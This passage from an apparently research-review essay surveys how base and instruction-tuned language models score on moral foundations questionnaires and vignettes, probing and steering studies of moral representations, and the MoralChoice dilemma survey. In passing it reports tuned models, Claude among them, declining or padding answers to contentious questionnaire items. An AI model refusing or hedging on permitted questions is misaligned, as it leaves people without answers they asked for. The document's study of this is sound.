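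The distances can't rule out noise either. A model that scored 2.5 on everything would be about 2.7 away from the moderate American averages given earlier, which falls between the two engines' distances from American moderates here. This comparison is rough because the human samples are different. Flat scores could also partly explain why most engines came out closest to a conservative group. They can't fully explain the result for DaVinci2, which scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on authority.

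Abdulhai and colleagues also tested whether a foundation score predicts behaviour. They looked for short prompts that raised each of DaVinci2's scores, then used them when asking the model to donate to Save the Children. It offered an average of $93 with no such prompt, $88 with the prompt that most raised its care score, and $145 with the one that most raised its loyalty score. The researchers take this as evidence that foundation scores are connected to behaviour, although a higher care score, which might be expected to increase donations, did not.

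### Frontier models on the vignettes

The 2023 results are now out of date. Kirgis's vignette study, published in November 2025, covers 21 tuned models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kirgis gave each model 116 vignettes, each in a separate query, and averaged ten answers where a developer did not expose answer probabilities. The human baseline is the average rating an American sample gave each vignette. The main measure is the average gap between model and human ratings within a foundation.

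The models ranked the foundations roughly as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as milder. They therefore placed more relative emphasis on care and fairness than Americans did on average. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially in OpenAI's models.

Random answers can't explain this, because a random answerer would rate all the vignettes about 2, including the social-convention controls, such as using an old rotary phone and refusing to buy a new one. Models from most developers rated those controls close to 0, but xAI's and Meta's models rated them at least as severely as people did.

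Kirgis also found that for almost every developer, larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline, with more emphasis on care, fairness and liberty and less on loyalty and authority. A developer's more capable models are usually also newer and have gone through later versions of its post-training, so the trend can't separate the effects of size and tuning. Kirgis states that the study can't determine whether the cause is pretraining or post-training. Models from the same developer tended to cluster together, which Kirgis considers consistent with an effect of post-training, but it is equally consistent with developers choosing different pretraining text.

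Care and fairness scores correlated only weakly across models, although the theory suggests they should move together. Care scores correlated strongly with sanctity and authority scores. Kirgis thinks this is because every developer tries hard to prevent toxic output. Reporting $E$ without the five scores behind it could mislead readers, because a rise in $E$ could come from care alone.

### Questionnaires give a different answer

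In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) replaced vignettes with statements from the 2009 research on liberals and conservatives, such as "If I saw a mother slapping her child, I would be outraged." They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored rate each statement on a six-point agreement scale. Wizard-Vicuna is an open model with few safety guardrails, but it is tuned like the others.

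When assigned no political role, the models agreed more with the items for every foundation than either human liberals or human conservatives did. The table gives the average differences, pooled over the four models. Its last row applies the formula for $E$ to these differences.

| Foundation | Models minus liberals | Models minus conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.18 | +0.73 |
| Fairness | +0.29 | +0.97 |
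| Loyalty | +0.95 | +0.66 |
| Authority | +1.30 | +0.48 |
| Purity | +1.70 | +0.65 |
| Relative emphasis $E$ | −1.08 | +0.25 |

These models score higher on harm and fairness than liberals do, but their emphasis on those two foundations relative to the others is much closer to that of conservatives. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to agree with statements in general, or that the wording of the prompt may have produced the high ratings. A general tendency to agree would also help explain another of their results. When they told the models to answer as a conservative, only the fairness score differed significantly from the default, falling by 0.34 points. The researchers interpret this as a similarity between the models' default reasoning and the models' idea of conservatism. But if the models agree with nearly everything by default, their answers would resemble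 a conservative profile even if the models did not have conservative values.

Scores vary considerably between models. Google's Gemma 4 best fits the popular picture of models that emphasize care and fairness. On the Norwegian questionnaire it scored 33.0 for care and 33.3 for fairness, about 6 points above the Norwegian averages, and stayed close to those averages on the other three foundations. Dividing its scores by the six items per foundation gives an $E$ of about 1.8, compared with 0.94 for the Norwegians. Qwen3-14B, in the same study, also scored above the Norwegians on care and fairness, but its purity score of 26.7 equalled their average for care. In *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B scored higher on authority (3.27) than on care (3.03).

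Frontier models clearly place high relative emphasis on care and fairness in vignettes, but the questionnaire results are mixed. The studies tested different models, so the instruments may not be the only cause of this difference. But Blumenau and Lauderdale showed that people's answers also change between abstract principles and concrete cases, and a single model's answers can too. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) gave both the MFQ and the vignettes to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 and found significant inconsistencies between the two.

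### The comparison nobody has published

Every model in the last two subsections is tuned. No published study appears to report MFQ, MFQ-2 or vignette scores for both the base and tuned versions of the same model.

Yu and colleagues came closest. They gave the MFQ-2 to seven matched pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, but they did so to see how intervening on a model's internal activations changes its scores. They report the change from each model's starting score but not the starting score itself, which they must have had to calculate the change.

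Some studies use "base" in other senses, so they can be mistaken for studies that fill the gap. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues call a post-trained model's responses "base" when the prompt assigns no political identity. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) seems to use the word for an ordinary tuned model before the experimenters trained it further.

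### Does tuning cause the emphasis?

People often take it for granted that post-training makes models care about harm and fairness. Written out, the argument is:

1. Tuned models put a high emphasis on care and fairness.
2. Their base models do not.
3. Nothing else differs between the two.
4. Therefore tuning caused the emphasis.

*AI Through the Human Lens* makes a version of this argument. It attributes high scores on fairness and liberty to RLHF, citing as evidence that tuned models score higher than people. But showing that tuning raised the scores requires a comparison with the base model, which could already have scored well above the human average. In that case, tuning might have done nothing or even lowered the score.

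The first premise is true of most frontier models on the vignettes. On questionnaires, it is often true of raw scores but less reliably true of relative emphasis. High raw scores alone don't support a conclusion about a model's priorities, which depend on how its scores compare across foundations.

**Did the emphasis come from the training text?** The second premise has almost no direct evidence. Base models learn from a lot of writing in which people condemn cruelty and unfairness, and they may have picked up the emphasis there. The LessWrong forum post *evidence of value convergence without rlhf* describes 50 trials in which the Qwen3-8B base model responded to a fictional plan to use a sentient alien species as unpaid labour. The model advised against the plan in 82 percent of them. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one scenario and one model, and the scenario doesn't involve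 loyalty, authority or sanctity to compare with care. Qwen's base models may also have seen assistant-like text in pretraining, as the earlier evidence on Qwen2.5 suggests. Still, the result is what we would expect if pretraining supplied much of the concern.

A defender of the argument can reply that concern in the text need not show up in the answers. In *Decoded but Unused*, Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz report a matched pair of models in which the pretrained network already contained information about how a text framed an event morally, but that information had no causal effect on its judgment until after instruction tuning. If something similar happens with questionnaires, a base model could absorb the emphasis and still have a flat profile until tuning made the emphasis affect its answers.

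That reply is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion. Tuning would then only bring out an emphasis that the model had already learned from its pretraining text. If so, a developer who wants a different profile may find that replacing the tuning examples that mention care does less than expected.

Neither model size nor pretraining text can explain a difference between the two models in a true matched pair, because both are the same. Size could explain differences only in the evidence people actually cite, which compares different models, and its effect there is inconsistent. Among the GPT-3 engines, the larger DaVinci2 was mostly closer to people than the smaller ones, whereas in Kirgis's data the larger models were further away. The studies used different instruments and very different generations of model, which may explain the conflict, but their results are a poor basis for assuming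 that size has one known effect that a researcher could subtract.

The wording of the items could explain some of the change in scores after tuning. A higher rating on any of the 30 scored MFQ items raises a foundation score, so if tuning makes a model more agreeable, every raw score rises. Relative emphasis removes most of this effect, but it does not correct for items that touch on more than one concern. One authority item states that men and women each have different roles to play in society. A tuned model may reject it because it was trained against sex discrimination, which is closer to a fairness concern than to a low regard for authority. If its rating drops from 4 to 0, the authority score falls by 0.67 and $E$ rises by 0.22, even though the model's answers about parents, laws and officers have not changed. A few such items could shift $E$ noticeably.

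The prompt around the items also affects the scores. In the Norwegian study, a short instruction to answer as an ordinary adult from a Nordic welfare society, with no mention of any foundation, brought the profiles of three models much closer to the Norwegian average. For Gemma 4, the squared distance from that average, adjusted for how much people vary, fell by 44 percent. The emphasis in a tuned model's default answers therefore comes partly from the assistant role it takes when it is given no other. This partly supports the argument, because post-training creates that role. But a base model and a tuned model may also differ in whose views they are expressing, as well as in what they value.

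Tuned models may score low on authority and purity because they avoid endorsing controversial statements about chastity, obedience or traditional roles. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to give middling answers to contentious items such as the one on gender roles, and that Claude at first declined to answer or added unwanted explanations. Nunes and colleagues could not get valid results from Gemini Pro or Llama 2. If a model holds back on authority and purity items but answers care items freely, the relative emphasis on care in its scores rises even if the model gives care no special weight.

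The models' caution about endorsing doctrines comes from post-training, so tuning still causes the measured emphasis. But it does so through a habit of avoiding controversy, and the scores don't show what a model would do when it can't avoid the issue. Kirgis also found the emphasis in vignettes about particular acts by strangers. Most of those acts are not politically sensitive, so refusals to endorse doctrines can't be the whole explanation. The low loyalty scores may have another source. Many loyalty vignettes involve someone being frank at the group's expense, like the employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis suggests that developers train models to be honest, and that honesty then competes with loyalty. In that case, tuning would lower the loyalty scores by promoting honesty.

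There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that further training *can* change foundation scores. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models* reports MFQ-2 scores for models before and after fine-tuning on a dataset meant to misalign them. On the study's own scale, the average care score rose from −0.43 to +0.15 and the average authority score from −0.25 to +0.17, while equality and purity changed by only about 0.13. These changes can't be used to estimate the effect of ordinary post-training, because the models were already tuned before the fine-tuning and ordinary post-training does not aim at misalignment. They do show that pretraining does not fix the profile. The type of tuning may also matter. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares OLMo models tuned to follow instructions with OLMo models tuned to reason at length, and finds that both the type of tuning and model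 size can affect how a model balances what is right against what it predicts people would do.

The causal argument is plausible but unproven, mainly because its second premise is untested. Testing it would not be difficult, because Ai2 has released OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 checkpoints from each stage, starting with the base model. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has already prompted all of them to study a different question. It gave the base models three worked examples, once with lists and other formatting and once without, to see what effect the formatting had. A researcher could give the same checkpoints the MFQ and the vignettes, including the attention checks and social-convention controls. If tuning only stretched every score away from the midpoint by a common factor, the base model already had the emphasis but expressed it less reliably. The causal claim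 would gain support if care and fairness rose by more than this common factor predicts on both instruments, and if the result still held after removing items like the one on gender roles.

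## How moral foundations are represented inside models before and after tuning

A flat questionnaire profile can't show whether a base model lacks a moral distinction or fails to apply it when answering. To try to find out which, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes in each layer as it processes text. Unlike the questionnaire research, much of this work compares base models with their tuned versions.

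Representing a moral foundation, using that representation, and endorsing the foundation are easily confused. A model *represents* a foundation if its activations distinguish text about that foundation from other text. It *uses* the representation if changing those activations changes its verdicts. It *endorses* the foundation if it judges violations to be wrong and gives them weight against other concerns. A model could represent sanctity without endorsing it, just as a historian can recognize a breach of a medieval purity rule without thinking that anybody did wrong.

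### Building and scoring a foundation direction

Yu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of how base and tuned models represent moral foundations. The latest version of their paper covers seven matched pairs: Llama-3.1 at 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The first version covered only two tuned models, so it couldn't show what tuning had changed.

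The dataset combines the Moral Foundations Vignettes with new items that GPT-5-mini wrote in the same style. It has between 216 and 242 one-sentence scenarios for each of the five foundations and for a control category, violations of social norms. Experts reviewed the new items, and 39 people rated a mixture of original and new ones. The average wrongness ratings were close, at 3.45 for the originals and 3.31 for the new ones on a five-point scale.

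Each model then read every vignette, and the researchers recorded its activations at the last token in each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is a list of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers. For a given layer, let $\bar h_{\text{care}}$ be the average list for the care vignettes and $\bar h_{\text{norm}}$ the average for the social-norm vignettes. The care direction is the difference between the two, rescaled to length one:

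$$v_{\text{care}} = \frac{\bar h_{\text{care}} - \bar h_{\text{norm}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{care}} - \bar h_{\text{norm}} \rVert}.$$

For example, if activations had only two numbers and the two averages were (3, 5) and (0, 1), the difference would be (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

All the vignettes describe somebody doing something objectionable, so subtracting the average for the social-norm controls removes much of what transgressions have in common. Yu and colleagues also scored the vignettes with an automatic sentiment tool to check whether the directions merely tracked negative wording. The loyalty vignettes scored more positive than the controls and the authority vignettes more negative, so a single "unpleasant text" direction can't explain all five.

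To check whether the directions work beyond short vignettes in one style, the researchers tested them on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation. The test included only posts with a single high-confidence label, none of which had been used to build the directions. A post's score is the dot product of the direction and the post's activations, $s = v \cdot h$. In the invented example, a post with activations (2, 1) scores $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$.

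If the care direction picks up care, posts about care should tend to score higher than non-moral comparison posts. The measure of separation is

$$\widetilde W_1 = \frac{W_1}{\sigma},$$

where $W_1$ is the average gap between the two groups when both are lined up from lowest score to highest, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread within a group. A separation of 0.5 means that the groups differ by about half of that spread.

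### What tuning changed in seven matched pairs

All 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation showed separation, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate (median 0.39) and loyalty the hardest (0.24). Qwen2.5-7B had the strongest separation of the base models, averaging 0.59 over the five foundations.

These differences are real but modest. In every combination, a randomly chosen labelled post scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post at least 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. At a separation of 0.71, the figure would be about 69 percent if the scores are normally distributed. The reported figures are somewhat too high because the researchers used the same posts to choose the layer with the greatest separation in the expected direction and to measure that separation.

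To measure the effect of tuning, Yu and colleagues compared each tuned model with its base model at the layer where the base model did best. Separation rose by 0.35 on care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 on sanctity in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, separation fell on all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. Llama-3.1-70B changed by no more than 0.14 on any foundation, and the other Qwen models showed smaller, mostly negative changes.

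This procedure favours decreases because it compares both models at the base model's best layer, which may not be the tuned model's best. A tuned model with equally good separation one layer later would appear to have lost some. The rises in Llama and Mistral are therefore more convincing than the falls in Qwen. Still, the curves for all layers show the tuned Qwen2.5 models usually peaking at a lower or similar level, so the procedure probably doesn't account for the whole decrease. The choice of separation measure matters less. The direction of change stayed the same in 34 of 35 comparisons when the researchers used the difference in means instead, and in 30 of 35 when they used the random-pair measure.

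In some layers a direction is reversed, so posts about the foundation score lower than the comparison posts. Averaged over the foundations, this happened in 33 percent of layers in the Llama-3.1-8B base model and 4 percent in its tuned version. For Llama-3.1-70B the rate fell from 25 to 3 percent. Reversal rates fell or stayed about the same in five of the seven pairs, and no pair got significantly worse. Tuning with Meta's recipe thus made the directions more consistent across layers, even in the 70B model, where it barely changed the best separation.

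All the models received the posts as plain text, without a chat template. A tuned model can behave quite differently in that format, as the earlier results on OLMo and Tulu showed, so some of these changes may not appear in its conversations with users.

The researchers also looked for finer structure with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions, called features, and approximate each activation list as a weighted sum of a few of them. Many features respond to a recognizable subject. For example, one care feature in the tuned Llama-3.1-8B responds to graphic descriptions of suffering, and another to online safety and filtering.

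For each foundation, Yu and colleagues averaged the similarity between the foundation direction and its ten closest dictionary features. Fairness and loyalty had the closest matches in the Llama-3.1-8B base model, while care and sanctity had the closest in the tuned version. The change for care fits the popular account of tuning, but it may come from the dictionaries rather than the model, because different makers built them using different methods. The base model's dictionary was trained on web-style pretraining text, while the tuned model's also drew on conversations. A dictionary trained on conversations with an assistant might well contain more features about suffering and safety. Attributing the shift to the model would require dictionaries trained in the same way on both versions.

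### Pushing the activations and watching the questionnaire

Separation shows that a model represents a foundation. To find out whether the representation can affect its answers, Yu and colleagues added the direction to the model's activations while it answered MFQ-2 items, a technique known as steering:

$$h' = h + \rho\,\bar r\,v.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the typical length of the activation vector in that layer, measured on ordinary web text, and $\rho$ is the size of the push as a fraction of $\bar r$. The experiment used seven values of $\rho$ from −0.20 to 0.20. An item's score is again the probability-weighted average of the ratings.

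In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose in a nearly straight line with $\rho$. The slope of that line measures how steerable the model is. For Llama-3.1-8B, the slope was 0.41 before tuning and 1.42 after, so the largest push moved the base model's score by about 0.08 points and the tuned model's by about 0.28. Mistral-7B's slope rose from 0.13 to 2.62. But in all four Qwen pairs, the base model's slope was two to four times as large as the tuned model's.

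A steeper slope doesn't mean stronger conviction, since firmly held answers should, if anything, be harder to shift. A shallow slope could also mean that the ratings were already near the end of the scale, or that the direction missed whatever determines the model's answers to these items. The paper omits the starting scores, so readers can't check whether the ratings were already near the end of the scale, or whether the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which shows clearer separation on care, also rates care more highly.

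To check that steering did not simply damage the models, the researchers tested 11 of the 14 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question. Within the range of steering strengths used, no model lost more than 2.25 percentage points. The tuned Qwen3 model, however, scored 26 percent before any steering, about the same as guessing, while its base version scored 76 percent. Reading the next-token probabilities apparently did not work for the tuned version. Both of the combinations that failed to respond linearly also involved this model, and its results are weak evidence of what tuning did to Qwen3.

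The slopes track only the matching foundation, so they can't rule out a general push toward agreement. A further experiment partly guards against this. The researchers built a direction from the difference between the care and authority vignettes and used it to steer answers to a separate questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. They first centred those answers to remove any general tendency to give high ratings. Pushing toward care should raise concern for others' welfare and lower concern for tradition and conformity. The changes had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 cases, or 76 percent.

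The same direction should also have made the models describe themselves as more liberal, but it did so in only 4 of the 14. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that post-training discourages models from stating a political position. The second explanation can't apply to the base Llama models, which described themselves as less liberal despite having no post-training.

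Each model was tested against seven predictions, including the political item. None held for Mistral's base model and all seven held for its tuned version, while all seven held for the base version of Qwen2.5-32B and only three for its tuned version. Tuning can therefore strengthen or weaken the link between a foundation direction and a model's wider values, depending on the model family, and the seven pairs show no single characteristic effect on moral representations.

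Pushing along the ten closest sparse features together produced an even larger change than pushing along the foundation direction in 17 of the 20 combinations tested. Dictionary features can therefore influence answers, regardless of how the differences between the dictionaries are interpreted.

### How the foundations relate to one another

Yu and colleagues found that loyalty and authority were close together in the activations of all 14 models, base and tuned. In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the separation between them was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the models, and sanctity was separate from all the other foundations in 12. The models therefore showed neither of the groups one would expect from moral foundations theory, in which care would be close to fairness, and loyalty, authority and sanctity would be close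 to one another.

They attribute the closeness of fairness, loyalty and authority to training that rewards compliance, both in pretraining and in tuning. The cluster is especially tight in three tuned models, which fits this explanation. But loyalty and authority are also close in the base models, so tuning can't be the main reason those two are close. Ordinary writing about armies, employers and families often mentions them together.

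Work on base models alone helps show how early this structure forms. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a linear probe for each of six moral foundations, including liberty, on Ai2's OLMo-2 1B base model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a weight for every activation, and together the weights define a direction in the model's activation space. Each probe learned to tell moral sentences from neutral ones matched for topic, length and grammar.

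Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The six directions had an average similarity of 0.26 in a representative layer, so they were clearly distinct but had something in common. As a control, Reblitz-Richardson built six probes in the same way for non-moral distinctions such as tense and grammatical number, and their average similarity was 0.013.

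The common element in the moral directions could be morality, but it could also be emotional charge, since sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more upsetting than their neutral counterparts. The control set can't settle this because ordinary positive and negative sentiment was only one of its six concepts. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing test as a set of emotional but non-moral contrasts. The finding is about as inconclusive as the human evidence on the question of whether all morality rests on harm.

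The individualizing and binding groups did not appear here either, although the test was very weak. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would occur by chance one time in ten. The most common grouping put care with sanctity, which Yu and colleagues found to be far from other foundations. The studies used different models, contrasts and ways of building directions, so any particular pairing is weak evidence of which foundations are close.

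Before training, the probes performed at chance and the directions were almost unrelated. Within 5,000 steps of pretraining, probe accuracy had reached 97 percent and the average similarity between directions had reached 0.34. The directions then slowly became less similar. Predicting text is evidently enough for a network to learn to distinguish moral subjects very early in pretraining, long before any tuning.

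Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on dilemmas that set one foundation against another. The directions for the two foundations involved explained only about 12 percent of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4 percent for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a sign that the model represents the conflict and has not already resolved it. That goes beyond the evidence, because the probes only distinguished dilemmas from neutral text and did not measure which side the model favoured.

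### From representation to verdict

Konrad and colleagues tested whether a base model applies what it represents, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-3-4B. They took 100 events from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones* and wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each. After giving the model a version, they asked it whether the actions were justified. They then compared its log-odds of "yes" over "no" between the sympathetic and condemning versions.

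| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for sympathetic or condemning framing | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift toward "yes" under sympathetic framing | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Dilemmas that shifted toward "yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Alignment of framing with judgment at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The last row gives the cosine similarity between the framing direction and the judgment direction, which shows how far the framing already points toward an answer. The framing direction is the average activation for the sympathetic versions minus that for the condemning ones. The judgment direction is the one that makes the final layer favour "yes" over "no". Before rounding, the similarity at layer 25 was 8.4 times as large in the tuned model as in the base model, but this ratio is unstable because the base model's value was close to zero. Comparing each model at its own best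 layer gives a factor of six. The absolute change is easier to interpret. The angle between the two directions fell from nearly 90 degrees in the base model to about 72 degrees in the tuned model.

Interventions confirmed that the tuned model used the framing. Replacing only its layer-20 activations for a sympathetic version with those for the condemning one produced 89 percent of the usual difference in verdict, and doing the reverse produced 52 percent. Neutralizing ten attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, cut the difference in verdict by 59 percent, while neutralizing ten random heads did not reduce it.

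Several controls rule out simpler explanations for the tuned model's shift. The shift persisted when the researchers replaced the characters' names and when they matched the style and emotional vocabulary of ten dilemmas. Positive and negative descriptions of food, music and weather barely aligned with the judgment direction at layer 25. Nine other tuned models also shifted toward "yes" under sympathetic framing, but the study did not include their base versions for comparison.

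One reason to be careful with the base model's result is that a probe can succeed by picking up on wording. Sympathetic and condemning accounts use different words, and reading those words off the activations takes no moral understanding. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) gives an example from tuned models. Its probe distinguished rule-based from consequence-based questions perfectly on familiar wordings, but its accuracy fell to 59 percent on 32 new wordings, where a hand-written list of keywords scored 75 percent. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) also reports that its probes partly depended on surface features of benchmark templates. Yu and colleagues' Reddit test is a better guard against this, because the posts look nothing like the vignettes.

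The other reason is that the base model may not treat the prompt as a yes-or-no question. Its preference for "yes" could then be much the same after every story, and its framing shift would be near zero even if it applied moral information well in other formats. Asking the same question about obviously right and obviously wrong acts would show whether the base model's answer ever changes.

There is good evidence that base models apply moral information when given a suitable prompt. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, studied seven matched pairs from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1B to 14B parameters. They had the models complete sentences such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally", a task that requires no tuning. The score is the probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving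 ones. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, all 14 models scored acceptable acts higher than unacceptable ones at a rate well above chance.

To find the components responsible, Liga and colleagues used pairs of phrases that differ in a word or two, such as comforting and mocking the child. They ran a model on the worse version but copied in the output of one attention head from the better version, and recorded how much the score changed. Repeating this for every head gives each an effect $e_h$ and a share of the total,

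$$\text{share}_h = \frac{|e_h|}{\sum_j |e_j|}.$$

Suppose two heads have effects of 0.06 and 0.02 before tuning and 0.03 and 0.01 after. The total has halved, but their shares of it are still 75 and 25 percent.

Something like this happened in several of the pairs. On the original 73 moral pairs, the shares of all the heads in a base model correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 with those in its tuned version. The total size of the effects changed more, and unevenly:

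| Matched pair | Change in total effect after tuning |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −14% |
| Gemma-2B | −13% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +13% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +20% |

Tuning changed the shares somewhat. On a new set of pairs, the correlation between base and tuned shares was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.88 to 0.96 for the other models. Measurement noise alone would leave it at 0.94 or higher. In three of the seven model pairs, the base model's most important head was not among the tuned model's top ten.

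The drop in effect size may also have little to do with morality. The score counts only 28 words, so a tuned model that puts more probability on other continuations will show smaller effects, even if it distinguishes comforting from mocking just as well. Tuned models are especially likely to do so in this test because they received plain text without their chat template.

### Heads that judge and directions that classify

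Liga and colleagues built controls to test whether the heads in this study can be called moral heads, which bears on whether tuning leaves a model's moral machinery in place. Besides 80 moral pairs, they used 107 pairs that call for another kind of judgment, such as whether it is prudent to inspect a tent before a camping trip or rude to avoid one's host at a party. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories confirmed which kind of judgment each pair involved.

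The ten heads identified in each model carried the same share of the effect on both kinds of pair (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.07). Removing them weakened the models' preference for the better version by roughly a fifth to a quarter, and at least as much for prudence, manners, taste and evidence as for morality. On the ETHICS scenarios, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for random heads. Since these heads contribute to many kinds of judgment, a model could keep using them after tuning and still condemn acts it previously excused, so their survival doesn't show that its moral priorities stayed the same.

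Heads selected on moral examples would look specialized for morality even if they weren't. To control for this, Liga and colleagues repeated the selection on the non-moral judgments. The resulting heads largely favoured their own category by as much as the moral heads did, which suggests that the selection, rather than a moral module, produced the apparent specialization.

The models could nonetheless identify which kind of standard a phrase involved. When the phrase was followed by "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. The researchers then computed a direction by subtracting the activations for other judgments from those for moral phrases, much as Yu and colleagues did, and added it to the models' activations. This made all 14 models more likely to call a matter moral. But when the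 prompt asked for a plain evaluation, adding the same direction lowered the scores of every kind of phrase, moral or not. Adding a different direction, built from acceptable minus unacceptable acts, raised the scores of all of them.

This is the most direct evidence that recognizing a moral subject and reaching a verdict on it are distinct inside these networks. They are still somewhat connected, since removing the information that a matter was moral weakened the moral verdict by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight smaller models.

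Liga and colleagues also found that the sparse features that seemed to mark moral content responded mainly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt. Their dictionaries captured little of the difference between the better and worse versions in each pair. Yu and colleagues' vignettes don't end in that word, so their features may not have the same flaw, but the finding is another reason not to rely on Llama's apparent shift toward care and sanctity.

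### Does structure before tuning rule out new moral positions?

Yu and colleagues conclude that tuning selectively rewires moral structure that pretraining created. The evidence supports this well for the directions they measured. Tuning may still create a model's moral positions, even though this structure exists before tuning.

That doesn't follow. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's wrongness rating for an act is

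$$R = b + \sum_f w_f s_f,$$

where $s_f$ measures how strongly the act's description registers as a violation of foundation $f$, and $w_f$ is the weight that the verdict gives to it. Suppose that a base model has a sanctity weight of zero. One developer's tuning raises it to 1.5 and another's leaves it alone. Both tuned models can have exactly the same $s_f$, and so the same separation on Reddit posts, but only one of them objects to desecration. Separation measures the $s_f$ and a moral position depends on the $w_f$.

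Konrad and colleagues' result looks much like a weight that was near zero before tuning and large afterwards. However, it concerns the model's susceptibility to a sympathetic telling of the same event, which is hardly a moral principle. Few people would say a model had acquired better values because its verdict now depended on who told the story.

Other findings are better evidence than separation that pretraining also supplies moral positions. Steering along the foundation directions changed the questionnaire answers of all seven base models, so these directions could already affect answers before tuning. The base models that Liga and colleagues tested already favoured comforting a child over mocking it, and they used largely the same heads as their tuned versions. Similarly, in an analysis of 13 models, *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that base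 models had a shared set of directions for moral endorsement, which supervised fine-tuning then reshaped.

At least some moral verdicts are present before tuning, and this may be true of most verdicts on acts that nearly everyone judges alike. These findings don't extend easily to the relative weight of care and loyalty, on which people and models differ. Steering also shows only that changing activations along a direction by a given amount can change an answer, not that the model relies on that direction without steering.

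Separation fell on all five foundations when Alibaba tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The tuned model may represent the same distinctions in other layers, or in a form that a single direction doesn't capture, so the drop doesn't show that moral considerations affect it less.

A better test would measure how much weight each model gives to each foundation. Researchers could remove each foundation direction in turn from a base model and its tuned version while the models rate vignettes, then measure how far the ratings for that foundation fall. Removing random directions of the same size would serve as a control. Researchers would also need baseline ratings and some obvious cases to check that the base model was answering the question. If removing care made the largest difference in both models and loyalty the smallest, tuning would have preserved the priorities as well as the concepts. If the order changed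 but the foundations were equally well separated in both models, tuning would have changed the model's moral priorities using concepts it already had.

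## Confidence in clear and ambiguous moral choices

A base model and its tuned version may prefer the same action in a dilemma but choose it at very different rates. If one picks the action 60 percent of the time and the other 99 percent, they look identical in a list of preferred actions. People asking for advice would notice the difference, because the first model gives the opposite advice in four conversations out of ten.

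### The MoralChoice survey

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) measures this kind of confidence with a survey called MoralChoice. The survey has 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, each with a short situation and two possible actions. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down and wait, or accelerate and hit the pedestrian. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can assist or refuse.

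The scenarios draw on ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality, such as "do not kill", "do not deceive" and "do your duty". For the low-ambiguity set, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 drafts in which one action follows a rule and the other breaks it. Three annotators judged whether one action was clearly preferable, and the researchers kept a scenario if the majority said yes. For the high-ambiguity set, the researchers wrote 100 scenarios and gave them as examples to an older OpenAI model, with instructions to add some detail that made breaking the rule more attractive. They then cut about 2,000 drafts to 680 themselves.

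Annotators recorded which rules each high-ambiguity action broke, but nobody asked them which action they preferred. So the label "high-ambiguity" reflects the researchers' judgment rather than a measured division of opinion. Some of these scenarios don't look very hard, such as one in which a student decides whether to pay a friend to write a final paper.

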